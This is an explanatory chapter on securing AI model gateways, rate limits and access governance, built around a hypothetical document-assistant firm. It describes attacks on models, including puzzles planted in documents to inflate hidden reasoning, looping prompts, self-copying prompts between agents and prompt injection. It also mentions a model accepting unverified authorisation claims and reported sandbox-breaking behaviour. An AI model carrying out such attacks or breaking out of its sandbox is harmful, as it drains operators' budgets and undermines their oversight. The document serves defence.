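An attacker who takes over an inference server can copy the model's weights, read the documents that customers send and alter the answers. In August 2025, Wiz disclosed a chain of flaws in Triton, Nvidia's inference server, that let an attacker with no credentials take it over. The attacker could make the server reveal an internal detail in an error message, then use that detail to take control. A gateway that forwards only ordinary requests for answers should have interrupted the attack, as long as the attacker had no other way to reach the server. Nvidia had a fix ready when Wiz published.

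In November 2025, Oligo, another security company, found a flaw shared by several inference servers and called it ShadowMQ. These servers split their work between processes that exchange data in a Python format called pickle, which can include code that runs when the receiver opens the data. Oligo found the unsafe pattern in software from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and in the open-source servers vLLM and SGLang. Developers had copied code between projects, so a fix in one didn't reach the copies. Operators can keep outsiders from exploiting the flaw by blocking access to the servers' internal connections from the rest of the network, but only the developers can remove it, by switching to a format that holds only data.

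A firewall is less help against an attack that arrives in a normal request. In February 2026, the vLLM project disclosed a flaw (CVE-2026-22778) that could let an attacker take over a server by asking a model to process a malicious video. Wrenfield's gateway would forward the video if it came from a valid customer. Apart from the fix, the best control is to turn off every kind of input that the service doesn't need, such as video for a document assistant.

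Many people run models without a gateway or a firewall, and a model server can easily end up open to strangers. In January 2026, researchers at SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 machines on the open internet running Ollama, a popular program for running models. They collected these over 293 days, so fewer would have been reachable at any one time. Many were probably home computers with little to steal except computing time.

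### One central gateway or many separate keys

A company could avoid concentrating its keys by giving each developer and program its own vendor key, but separate keys are hard to keep track of. KrebsOnSecurity's *DOGE Denizen Marko Elez Leaked API Key for xAI* (2025) describes a US government employee who published a key to xAI's models in a public code repository. The key gave access to at least 52 models and still worked after the repository was removed. With a gateway, the leaked key would have been a virtual one that an administrator could cancel at once.

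In exchange for the added risk, a company can lose less money when keys leak. As a rough example with invented figures, suppose 30 of Wrenfield's developers and programs need the vendor's model, each key has a 5% chance of leaking in a year, and each leak of a vendor key costs $20,000. Separate vendor keys would then cost Wrenfield an average of $30,000 a year (30 × 0.05 × $20,000). Virtual keys might leak just as often, but if limits and quick cancellation keep each loss to $2,000, the average falls to $3,000 a year.

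A takeover of the gateway could expose as much as all 30 keys together, or $600,000, compared with that saving of $27,000. On these figures, the gateway is worth having if the chance of a takeover is below 4.5% a year ($27,000 ÷ $600,000). A well-isolated gateway that is updated promptly can probably stay below that, but one that is open to the internet and months behind on its updates probably can't, judging by LiteLLM's record in 2026. The calculation leaves out the customers' documents, which may be worth more than the keys.

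Wrenfield can reduce the cost of a takeover by giving each application its own vendor key at the gateway, with a separate spending cap and only the permissions that application needs. An attacker inside the gateway could still use all of the keys, but if the caps held the loss to $5,000 a key, a takeover would cost $150,000 instead of $600,000.

Isolation is harder for Wrenfield than for a company whose gateway serves only its own staff, because Wrenfield's customers have to reach the gateway over the internet. Wrenfield could use two gateways. The outer gateway would check customers' credentials. Only the inner gateway would hold the vendor keys, and it would accept connections only from the outer one and connect only to the vendor and Wrenfield's inference server. Wrenfield would put the administrative functions of both on a private network. If the outer gateway replaced each customer's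 credential with its own before passing on a request, a malicious key like the one in the SQL injection would never reach the database behind the inner gateway. An attacker who took over the outer gateway could still read customers' documents as they passed through.

A company that uses separate keys may still be exposed to LiteLLM's flaws. Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* reports Check Point's warning that other AI platforms include LiteLLM, so a company can be running it without having deliberately installed it. Wrenfield has thousands of customers to tell apart, so a central gateway is worth the risk if someone is responsible for updating it within a day. A firm with two developers and one vendor may be safer with two capped keys and no gateway to maintain.

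## Rate limits, quotas and spending caps

A cap on a vendor key limits what a thief can spend with it, but gateways also set limits for other reasons. Some limits keep the service running when too many requests arrive at once. Others control spending, or slow an attacker who must send thousands of queries to learn anything useful. A limit that suits one purpose may be useless for another. A monthly budget won't stop a burst of requests from overloading a server, and a limit of 100 requests a second could prevent that overload but still let a thief run up a huge bill.

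A rate limit caps requests or tokens over a short period, typically a minute. A quota is an allowance, often for a day or a month, though some vendors also call their per-minute limits quotas. A spending cap limits the amount of money spent.

### The token bucket

Loyola University Chicago's *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter on computer networks, describes a common way to enforce a rate limit. An imaginary bucket fills with tokens at a steady rate, and a sender must remove one for each packet of data it sends. Tokens that arrive when the bucket is full are lost. "Permits" is a clearer name for these tokens, because "token" can also mean a fragment of text or a credential.

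For each caller, a gateway needs to store only the number of permits left and the time it last updated that number. When a request arrives, the gateway does the following:

1. It multiplies the time since the last update by the refill rate, r, and adds that many permits, up to the bucket's capacity, B.
2. If the bucket holds at least one permit, it removes one and forwards the request.
3. If not, it refuses the request, usually with an error numbered 429, and may tell the caller how long to wait.

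A caller with a full bucket starts with B permits, the bucket's capacity, and gains at most rt more in time t, where r is the refill rate, so they can send at most B + rt requests. With a capacity of 20 and a refill rate of one a second, that allows up to 80 requests in the first minute and 3,620 in the first hour. The capacity affects the size of bursts but hardly changes the long-run total. An engineer who wants "60 a minute" and sets the capacity to 60 with the same refill rate will allow up to 120 in the first minute.

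Anthropic's *Rate limits* says the company's API uses a token bucket and might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. A program that sends ten requests at once can therefore get errors even if it sends nothing else that minute.

The OWASP AI Exchange warns that the real limit can also be looser than the configured one when a service runs in several instances. If Wrenfield ran four copies of its gateway and each kept its own buckets, a customer who reached all four could send four times the configured limit.

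### What to count

Limiting the number of requests works badly for language models because requests differ so much in size. At 60 requests a minute, a customer who sends 500 tokens per request uses 30,000 tokens a minute, while one who sends 100,000 tokens per request uses 6 million, or 200 times as much. The gateway can fix this by counting each token, rather than each request, against the limit.

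| Limit | What it controls | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | Rapid guessing and probing | A few enormous requests |
| Input tokens per minute | The work of reading documents | Short questions with long answers |
| Output tokens per minute | The work of writing answers | Long documents with one-word answers |
| Requests in progress (concurrency) | Server memory and queues | Short requests sent around the clock |
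| Money per day or month | The bill | A sudden overload, or an attack made of cheap queries |

Concurrency depends on how long requests take as well as how often they arrive. If a caller sends 60 requests a minute and each takes five seconds, an average of five are in progress at once. If each takes two minutes, the average rises to 120 at the same request rate.

Most services combine several of these limits. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic allows customers on its lowest standard tier 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. A customer who averages more than 500 input tokens per request will reach the input limit before the request limit. Text read from a cache (a store of input Anthropic has already processed) doesn't count toward the input limit, so a customer with 80% of their input in the cache could send 10 million input tokens a minute.

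Amazon's model service, Bedrock, has dropped request limits for some models. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint* gives Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 as examples of models with only token quotas.

### Reserving room for an answer of unknown length

A gateway can count the input tokens before a request runs, but the length of the answer isn't known until the model finishes. If the gateway checked only the tokens already used, a caller could start 100 long answers at once while almost none of their allowance had been used.

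One solution is to deduct quota before the model answers and correct the amount later. The calling program sets a maximum length for the answer, usually in a setting named max_tokens. According to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, Bedrock deducts the input plus this maximum from the caller's quota at the start, adjusts the deduction while the model writes, and finalizes it at the end. In one of AWS's examples, a request has 4,000 tokens of new input, a maximum of 32,000 and an answer of 1,000. Bedrock first deducts 36,000 tokens. The final deduction is 9,000, because each output token of that model uses five tokens of quota, so the answer uses 5,000 on top of the input. For some newer models, an output token uses 10 or 15.

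Large token reservations can block legitimate callers. AWS's *tpm rpm quota monitoring dashboard for amazon bedrock* describes a program that sets no maximum output length, so Bedrock reserves 65,000 tokens for a 100-token answer. A quota of 2 million tokens a minute would have room for only 30 such requests at once.

Reservations can also be too small. In the first example, Bedrock doesn't multiply the maximum by five when it makes the reservation. If the model wrote all 32,000 tokens, the request would use 164,000 tokens of quota, over four times the amount reserved. Bedrock would correct the figure only once the model was already writing.

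Anthropic ignores the maximum and counts output tokens as the model produces them, so a high maximum doesn't use up honest callers' quota. Another Bedrock endpoint combines the two methods. According to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, it reserves the maximum against the input quota, counts output as it appears, and stops the model mid-answer if the output quota runs out. It marks these answers as cut off. Wrenfield's software should check for that mark, because an answer about a tenant's notice period could be misleading if it loses a final sentence that contains an exception.

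### How long a limit delays an attack

Suppose an attack needs N queries, and the attacker has k accounts that can each send r queries per unit of time. The attack takes

T = N / (kr).

The OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of 10,000 queries at one a minute, which take about a week. Split across 100 accounts, they take 100 minutes.

If the buckets start full, each account can send the first B of its N/k queries at once, which reduces the time further, to (N/k − B)/r. With a capacity of 20, the 100 accounts would need 80 minutes. With 500 accounts, each would have 20 queries to send, and the limit would cause no delay.

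The defender's best option is often to make accounts harder to get. OWASP suggests identity checks, multifactor authentication and CAPTCHAs. Anthropic may start new organisations on limits below its standard ones, which reduces r for new accounts. If Wrenfield gave new accounts a tenth of the usual rate, the 100-minute attack would take almost 17 hours. It should limit each firm as well as each employee, because otherwise one firm could create 100 employee logins and multiply its allowance. Determined attackers may still get through, since some campaigns to copy models have used thousands of accounts.

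Slowing an attack helps only if someone notices it before it ends. METR took three weeks to notice its thief. In that time, one account could have sent those 10,000 queries three times.

OWASP also gives rough query counts for different attacks. The last column below applies a limit of one query a minute to one account, using invented counts within OWASP's ranges.

| Attack | Queries needed | Delay |
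|---|---|---|
| Making a model err, or reconstructing its training data, without knowledge of the model | Thousands | 3,000 take 50 hours |
| The same attacks with full knowledge of the model | About a tenth as many | 300 take 5 hours |
| Prompt injection, or extracting sensitive data | Dozens to hundreds, or a standard input that already works | 200 take over 3 hours; one takes no time |
| Adversarial patch (a small change to one part of an input, such as a sticker in a photo) | Tens | 30 take half an hour |
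| Testing whether a person's record was in the training data | One or more for a known person, many for a long list | From none to days |
| Copying a model's behaviour | More for a greater variety of inputs | Longest for a general-purpose copy |
| Transfer of an attack developed on a similar model | None to develop it | None |

These figures are useful for planning but too rough to set a precise limit. They show that rate limits do little against attacks that need only one request, such as the tenant's doctored lease or an input already perfected on Wrenfield's public base model.

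### Resource exhaustion and denial of wallet

Resource exhaustion means using so much computing power that a service slows down, stops or costs too much to run. SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models* distinguishes denial of service, which makes the service unavailable, from denial of wallet, which leaves it running but drives up the owner's bill. An attack on Wrenfield's own model would mostly cause delays because Wrenfield has a fixed number of servers, while the same attack on the vendor's model would mostly cost money.

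An attacker can send more requests or make each one take more computation. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the second method with "sponge examples", inputs crafted to make a neural network use much more energy or time than usual. Other researchers soon extended the idea to translation programs, according to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Small changes to the input sentence delayed the token that marks the end of the translation, so the program kept writing towards its maximum length.

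Reasoning models give attackers more to exploit because they generate reasoning before they answer. Vendors charge for this reasoning but often hide it from users. Zhang and colleagues note that such a model may generate a long chain of reasoning even for 2 + 3. They distinguish overthinking, where the model stays on task and eventually stops, from unbounded drift, where it may loop without reliably stopping. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) describes a looping attack called Deadlock, which keeps prompting a model to write words like "Wait" or "But" just as it finishes a step.

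An attacker doesn't need an account if the model reads documents the attacker controls. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid laborious puzzles in text that a model would consult to answer another person's question. The model worked through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning, then usually gave the user a normal answer. The researchers also planted puzzles in files that coding agents read.

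| System and task | Reasoning tokens, normal | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, questions about a short passage | 160 | 7,440 | 46 times |
| o1, general factual questions | 570 | 7,150 | 13 times |
| GPT-5, questions about a short passage | 150 | 2,940 | 20 times |
| OpenCode with Kimi K2.6, programming | 722 | 9,175 | 13 times |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, programming | 186 | 795 | 4 times |
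| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, programming | 225 | 622 | 3 times |

The programming rows show the most effective of three hiding places for each agent. All the agents' programs still passed their tests, so a user would have had little reason to suspect an attack. Newer models were no more resistant. Under attack, Claude 3.7 used 1,710 reasoning tokens, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used about 3,900.

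The multiples can make the attack look more expensive than it is, because the normal figures are so small. Kumar and colleagues give a price of $50 per million tokens for Fable 5, so 3,900 tokens cost about 20 cents. If the property firm asked about a doctored lease five times, the reasoning would cost Wrenfield about a dollar. But if an assistant read a poisoned web page for 100,000 users a day, the assistant's operator could pay nearly $20,000 a day. The attack is therefore a bigger problem for services that read popular public pages than for Wrenfield, whose customers mostly upload private documents.

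*CODE* (2026) proposes another version of the attack for systems that search a document collection, in which planted contradictions prolong the model's reasoning. Wrenfield might see some of this longer reasoning even without an attacker, because real contracts also contradict each other.

A paying customer can attack more directly. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) generates puzzles that made models write an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,222 and 4,276 for two sets of ordinary questions. However, problems from a mathematics competition produced 12,338, so an attacker could get almost two-thirds as many tokens by using old competition problems. The method also seems to work poorly when hidden in a document. Kumar and colleagues tested this on o1 and found an increase of only about a tenth, though they were comparing it with their own attack.

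Filters may not catch these attacks, because a puzzle isn't harmful text. Three commercial and open-source guardrails flagged none of Kumar and colleagues' attacks. It worked better to have another model paraphrase the document first. In one version of the attack, this brought a sixfold increase down to below the normal level, but accuracy also fell, from 60% without an attack to 50%.

Wrenfield would do better to cap the output, including the hidden reasoning, and to decide how much reasoning to allow from the employee's question alone. If the document influenced that decision, its author could ask for more reasoning. Even with a cap, the model may use its whole allowance on the puzzle, and Wrenfield would then pay for an empty answer.

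Agents need further limits, because one request can set off many model calls and leave programs running in the background. Zhang and colleagues describe CORBA, an attack in which a prompt copies itself from agent to agent and keeps them all busy. OWASP recommends capping tool calls, outgoing API calls and steps for each agent and session. When an agent reaches a hard limit, the system should stop it cleanly and raise an alert.

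### Where OWASP ranks the problem

OWASP's separate top ten list of risks for language-model applications includes all of this under "unbounded consumption", which means any failure to control how much a model is used, whether the result is an outage, a huge bill or a copied model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that this risk rose from tenth place to sixth in the August 2026 edition. SC Media's list places it just after data and model poisoning and just before misinformation.

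The ranking mostly reflects expert opinion. According to Cyber Security News, a vote among practitioners counted for about 75% and incident data for 25%. The data came from 7,714 incidents in public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time there had been enough data to influence the list.

The vote can far outweigh the data. OWASP says prompt injection, which ranked first, would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. It attributes the rise of unbounded consumption to the resources and money needed to deal with it. The risk's sixth-place ranking therefore shows that practitioners find it expensive, but not how often it happens. Public databases may also undercount it, since a company with an unexpected bill has little reason to report it there.

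### Limits for one account and limits for everyone

Per-account limits stop one customer from using up the service, but an attacker can get around them by using more accounts. A global limit caps total use, however many accounts there are. The usual objection is that an attacker who uses up the global limit shuts out every other customer.

Wrenfield can't avoid this by dividing its capacity equally. Suppose its servers can process 2 million tokens a minute. Each of its 2,000 customers would get 1,000 tokens a minute, so a customer would wait eight minutes to ask about one 8,000-token lease. Wrenfield could allow each customer 40,000 tokens a minute, assuming that few are busy at once, but then 50 accounts could use all the capacity.

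The objection is weaker than it seems for Wrenfield's own servers, because those 50 accounts would exhaust them with or without a global limit, and orderly refusals are better than a crash. Wrenfield could also limit accounts less than a month old to a fifth of total capacity between them, which would leave four-fifths for everyone else however many new accounts an attacker opened. The attacker would then need to steal established accounts to exhaust the rest.

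Wrenfield also has to divide up its allowance from the vendor. Anthropic, for example, applies its limits to a whole organisation, so all 2,000 of Wrenfield's customers would share one allowance. An organisation can set lower limits for individual workspaces. In Anthropic's example, an organisation with 40,000 input tokens a minute limits one workspace to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others. Wrenfield could use workspaces to separate testing from customer traffic, but its own gateway would have to set the limits for each customer.

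The objection is stronger against monthly spending caps. Anthropic's standard tiers cap spending at $500, $1,000 and $200,000 a month, and a customer who reaches the cap loses access until the next month unless they get a higher limit. A thief spending $125,000 an hour, as in the case Help Net Security described, would reach $1,000 in 29 seconds. If that happened on the third of the month, Wrenfield would avoid a ruinous bill but might lose the stronger model for four weeks.

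A daily cap at Wrenfield's gateway, set well below the vendor's monthly cap, would limit such an outage to a day at most, provided the thief had stolen a virtual key rather than the vendor's key. Until the cap reset, the gateway could send questions to Wrenfield's own model, which might give worse answers but wouldn't add to the vendor's bill.

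## Who may use which model

Model access governance is the set of rules and processes that determine who may use a model, under which safeguards and for how long. Safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its inputs and outputs, stop it from giving certain kinds of help. Rate limits and spending caps control how much a caller can use the model.

Authentication can show that a request came from the property firm, but not whether the firm's plan includes the vendor's stronger model. Controlling who may call a model is also separate from controlling who can copy its weight file. Anyone with a copy of Wrenfield's file can run the model on their own machine, where the gateway's rules don't apply, and can fine-tune it to refuse less. Wrenfield has no file for the vendor's model, but it still has to decide which staff and customers may call it.

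Permission to "use the vendor's model" is too vague to enforce. A useful rule specifies:

- the model version
- the safeguards that apply
- the tools attached, because a model that can send e-mail can do more damage than one that only answers
- the data within reach
- the purpose

Purpose is the hardest of these to check. A support engineer who opens a customer's contract to investigate a fault sends the same request as one who is just curious. The gateway can at least require the number of an open support ticket.

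### Access rules inside an organisation

Wrenfield would start with an inventory of every model it runs or calls. Each entry should list the model's version, supplier, host machines, safeguards, tools and data, and the owner, who decides who may use it. A model without an owner may stay on a test server for years because nobody is responsible for switching it off.

RAND lists three ways to write access rules. Role-based access control assigns permissions by job, such as support engineer. Attribute-based access control uses facts about the user, the resource (such as whether a document is confidential) and the circumstances. Relationship-based access control depends on a link between the user and the resource, such as the user's firm owning the lease.

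Roles are easy to understand but multiply quickly. Suppose Wrenfield has four kinds of staff, two models, three classes of data and two e-mail settings. If every combination needed its own role, Wrenfield would need 48 roles (4 × 2 × 3 × 2). A single attribute rule, such as "no confidential documents without filters", covers many of those combinations. RAND repeats OWASP's advice to prefer attributes and relationships to roles where appropriate. However, attribute rules depend on accurate labels. If a script marks a customer's contract as test data, the rule will let it through.

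The gateway enforces part of this with an allowlist of the models each principal may call, and refuses requests for any other model. The list should name exact versions, because the vendor could point an alias such as "latest" at an unreviewed model.

A person who wants access to a model states why they need it, and the model's owner approves or refuses the request. Nobody should approve their own request. Each approval should have an expiry date, because people rarely ask for their access to be removed when they no longer need it.

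In periodic recertification, the owner reviews existing permissions and renews the ones that people still need. Busy owners may approve a long list without reading it. Wrenfield could show them when each person last used the model and let a permission lapse if nobody confirms it.

Recertification is too slow a way to remove access from people who leave or change jobs. If Wrenfield recertified every 13 weeks, someone who changed jobs at a random moment would keep their old access for six and a half weeks on average. Wrenfield should remove old access the same day, which requires connecting the access system to its personnel records.

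Emergency revocation lets Wrenfield cut off access before anyone knows exactly what went wrong. Wrenfield should be able to suspend a single person, model or tool. If the assistant began mailing documents to strangers, Wrenfield could switch off e-mail for every customer and leave the rest of the service running. For agents, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends logging every decision to permit or deny an action, with a short reason, in storage the agent can't modify. It also recommends watching for high denial rates, which can mean that an agent or its user is testing which actions are allowed.

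### One permitted request and one refused

Part of Wrenfield's access table might look like this:

| Who | Model | Safeguards | Tools | Data | Purpose | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's employee | Own model, release 12; vendor's model if the firm's plan includes it | Standard filters | E-mail to addresses the employee has confirmed | Documents the employee can open | The firm's own document work | With the firm's contract |
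| Customer's software | Own model, release 12 | Standard filters | None | Folders the firm has chosen | Summaries | After 90 days |
| Support engineer | Own model, release 12 | Standard filters | None | Documents attached to an open ticket | Investigating that fault | When the ticket closes |
| Security tester | Own model, releases 12 and 13 | Filters off, on a test server | Imitation e-mail | Invented documents | Testing before release | After 14 days |

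Suppose an employee of the property firm asks the vendor's model about a lease and wants to e-mail the answer to the tenant. The gateway identifies the employee, finds that the firm's plan includes the model, and confirms that the version is on the allowlist. The document store checks that the employee is allowed to open the lease. The e-mail service checks that the employee has confirmed the tenant's address. Every check succeeds, so the message goes out, and each service logs its decision.

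Suppose a security tester, nine days into a 14-day permission, wants to reproduce a customer's complaint. The tester asks release 13, with its filters off, to summarise the customer's real contract. The tester's credential is valid, the permission hasn't expired and the model is on the list. But the document store has labelled the contract as customer data, and the table allows this tester only invented documents, so the store blocks the request. The tester can instead write an invented contract with the same fault.

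A rule based only on the tester's role and the model would have allowed the request. Even the better rule fails if the tester pastes the contract's text into a prompt, because the pasted text has no label. Wrenfield can make this less likely by denying testers access to the document store.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

Developers of the strongest models also decide which customers may use them, and for what. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* presents one model under two names. Anthropic released Fable to the public. It gave Mythos, which has some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, a programme run with the US government. Glasswing had grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries by early June 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps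 Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

The next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to look for security flaws in source code. It blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with because they lack the source code. It also blocks penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw).

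On most interfaces, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable blocks. A company that has approved Fable may therefore get answers from a model it hasn't reviewed. Its allowlist won't prevent this, because the vendor switches the model. Reviewers should ask whether the log records which model answered.

The safeguards greatly affect what a user can do. In one of Anthropic's tests, which involved turning known Firefox crashes into working exploits, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts with its safeguards off. Anthropic didn't report Fable's results because Fable's filters sent the tasks to Opus 4.8 so consistently that the scores would have been nearly the same as that model's.

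### Who can get Mythos

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, only certain US organisations could use it, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. In October Anthropic opened it to more applicants and set up three tiers. The terms in this table are from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as they stood in early December:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
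|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

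Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs evidence such as an accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. An internal red team (staff who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses) must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

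Applicants also have to attest to their own security. Red Team Access requires background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. From December 15, 2026, even Defense Access will require programs to use short-lived credentials instead of static API keys. However, a customer could attest to having these controls without having them.

On Anthropic's developer platform, an administrator assigns the approval to a workspace and adds the people who need it, so approval alone doesn't give everyone in an organisation access. For the two higher tiers, every administrator counts towards the user limit. A company with 70 testers and eight administrators would exceed the Red Team limit of 75, and all its workspaces would lose access until it removed three people.

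Anthropic monitors members of the programme for misuse and by default requires them to let it retain their data. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support human review of automated warnings, so Anthropic limits the programme there to organisations exempt from data retention. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

Anthropic's terms changed between October and December. The October version set a target of seven business days for every applicant, and companies could not yet apply to build the restricted models into products. By December they could apply to do so for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. The successor models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, had also come out by then. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that companies on Anthropic's Enterprise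 plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a code-scanning product, without joining the programme.

Wrenfield's security team could apply for Defense Access to investigate flaws in its gateway. The team would need its own workspace, separate from customer traffic. Wrenfield could not use Mythos for its document assistant, because Anthropic isn't accepting applications for products in which customers write prompts and read the model's answers.

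### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI's similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, started in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says approval depends on identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

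Since September 1, 2026, individual members of OpenAI's trusted cyber access program have needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login key held on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A thief with only the member's password can't log in. Members who don't comply can still use ChatGPT but return to standard model access.

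The contract for organisations limits access to named accounts, keys and users. A member may not share or sell access without OpenAI's written consent, and must report any suspected misuse immediately. The usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply, so a company could face a very large claim if an attacker misuses its access. A separate government tier covers only approved defensive work for government systems and protected infrastructure.

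OpenAI also restricts GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

### Restrictions by country

Some vendors refuse service to whole countries. They can enforce these bans by checking a customer's network address, billing address, identity documents and ownership. Network addresses are the easiest to fake, since a caller can route traffic through a server in a permitted country. Billing checks can miss a subsidiary in a permitted country whose parent company is based in a banned one, because the subsidiary's billing details are accurate.

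Location can also affect an individual application, because Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and whether someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Wrenfield could break a vendor's regional rules without noticing. If it has customers in a country the vendor doesn't serve, their questions reach the vendor under Wrenfield's key. Wrenfield should add each customer's country to its access rules and send requests from countries the vendor doesn't serve to its own model.

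### Does restricting access work?

The case for keeping a model's most dangerous abilities from the public depends on four premises:

1. The ability is scarce, so an attacker who is refused can't easily get the same help elsewhere.
2. Vetting separates good users from bad ones.
3. Approved users can't pass the access on.
4. Defenders use the delay to fix flaws before attackers catch up.

The ability to find flaws seems much less scarce than the ability to exploit them. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, a weaker model, on open-source software. Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 got the top score for exploiting a flaw on 17 targets, compared with four for Opus 5. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 wrote working exploits in 52% of attempts, compared with 98% for Mythos 5.1. These results support Anthropic's decision to let the public search source code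 for flaws but not write exploits.

They compare only Anthropic's own models, though. Help Net Security reports some evidence about rivals, from a security firm that Anthropic did not name. One in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tested, and each of the rest had been found by at least one of them.

Restricting who may use a model keeps an ability scarce only until somebody publishes an open-weight model with the same ability. Nobody vets the people who download that model, and they can train away its safeguards. Reviewers therefore have to check again with each open-weight release whether the restriction still keeps the ability scarce.

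**Vetting.** An identity check shows who someone is, but not what they intend to do. Even a fairly accurate vetting process can admit attackers and refuse many honest applicants. In an invented example, 10,000 people apply, 100 of them with bad intentions. A vendor that catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest applicants would admit 10 attackers and turn away 495 honest people.

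Wrongful refusals are easier to see than wrongful approvals, because honest people complain when they are refused. *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, is a complaint from someone who says they work in security at a large company. Anthropic's programme accepted them instantly. OpenAI's programme refused them as an individual even though they had passed the identity check, and support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had reasons it didn't give.

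The model itself may be a weak second check on attackers who gain access to it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. An approved user who lies about having permission to test a system could well get help from the model, so the vendor has to rely on monitoring to catch them.

OpenAI says it expects vetting, combined with its other safeguards, to reduce the risk of misuse substantially, but not to prevent all misuse.

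The contracts forbid sharing, but they don't bind thieves, such as the network that Microsoft sued for reselling stolen access. Short-lived credentials and hardware passkeys are better protection against thieves, but they don't stop a dishonest member from using the model legitimately and then selling the exploit it wrote. An exploit is an ordinary file, so the buyer needs no account. Limits on who can use the model reduce the number of people who could do this, and retained data may help the vendor trace it afterwards.

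Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has used successive Claude models to look for flaws. One of its engineers told Anthropic that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. The decline in bugs is what the argument about the delay predicts, though Mozilla worked closely with Anthropic and might be inclined to praise the model.

Most defenders waited longer than Mozilla for access. Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos Preview, the first model in the line, on April 7, 2026, and independent researchers could apply for a Mythos model from October 6. If open-weight models had matched Mythos Preview within those six months, attackers would have had its capabilities before many defenders did. In the meantime, Anthropic offered some defenders weaker models with reduced safeguards.

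A fix also protects people only once they install it, and most of the exposed LiteLLM gateways that TrendAI found lacked an important fix. A delay therefore helps a browser that updates itself much more than it helps software that users update by hand.

The argument justifies temporarily restricting the use of models to write exploits, provided the vendor uses the time to give defenders access. It is weak for restricting their use to find flaws in source code, because the public already has models that are about as good at that.

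### Fairness and private power

Restricted access favours large organisations, which have compliance staff and certificates. A small open-source project may have neither, even if thousands of companies depend on its code. To address this, Anthropic accepts individuals for Defense Access and lets small testing firms qualify for Red Team Access with other evidence, such as two certified testers and a recent client reference. This solves much of the problem for defensive work, but it doesn't help a researcher who works alone and needs to write exploits, because the higher tiers exclude individuals.

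A more basic objection is that private companies decide who may use the best tools for defending a hospital or a bank. Both vendors reserve the right to withdraw access at their sole discretion. They may also compete with the applicants, since Anthropic sells its own code-scanning product.

The usual argument for letting developers decide who gets access is that somebody has to, and that a developer who could be blamed for an attack has good reason to be careful. Governments could decide instead, and the US government already takes part in reviews for Anthropic's highest tier, but a hospital in Brazil might not consider that an improvement. An independent appeal would be a more useful reform, because under Anthropic's current rules a refused applicant can reapply after seven days, but only to the same company.

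False blocks also affect people who never apply. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's filters stop some harmless work, because it chose a wide safety margin. In early testing of Fable 5.2, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1, and it says the protection is just as strong.

### Losing a vendor's permission

A company can lose access to a model without breaking any rule. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, which makes a code editor. SpaceX develops the Grok models, which compete with OpenAI's. OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of November 12, giving Cursor 76 days' notice.

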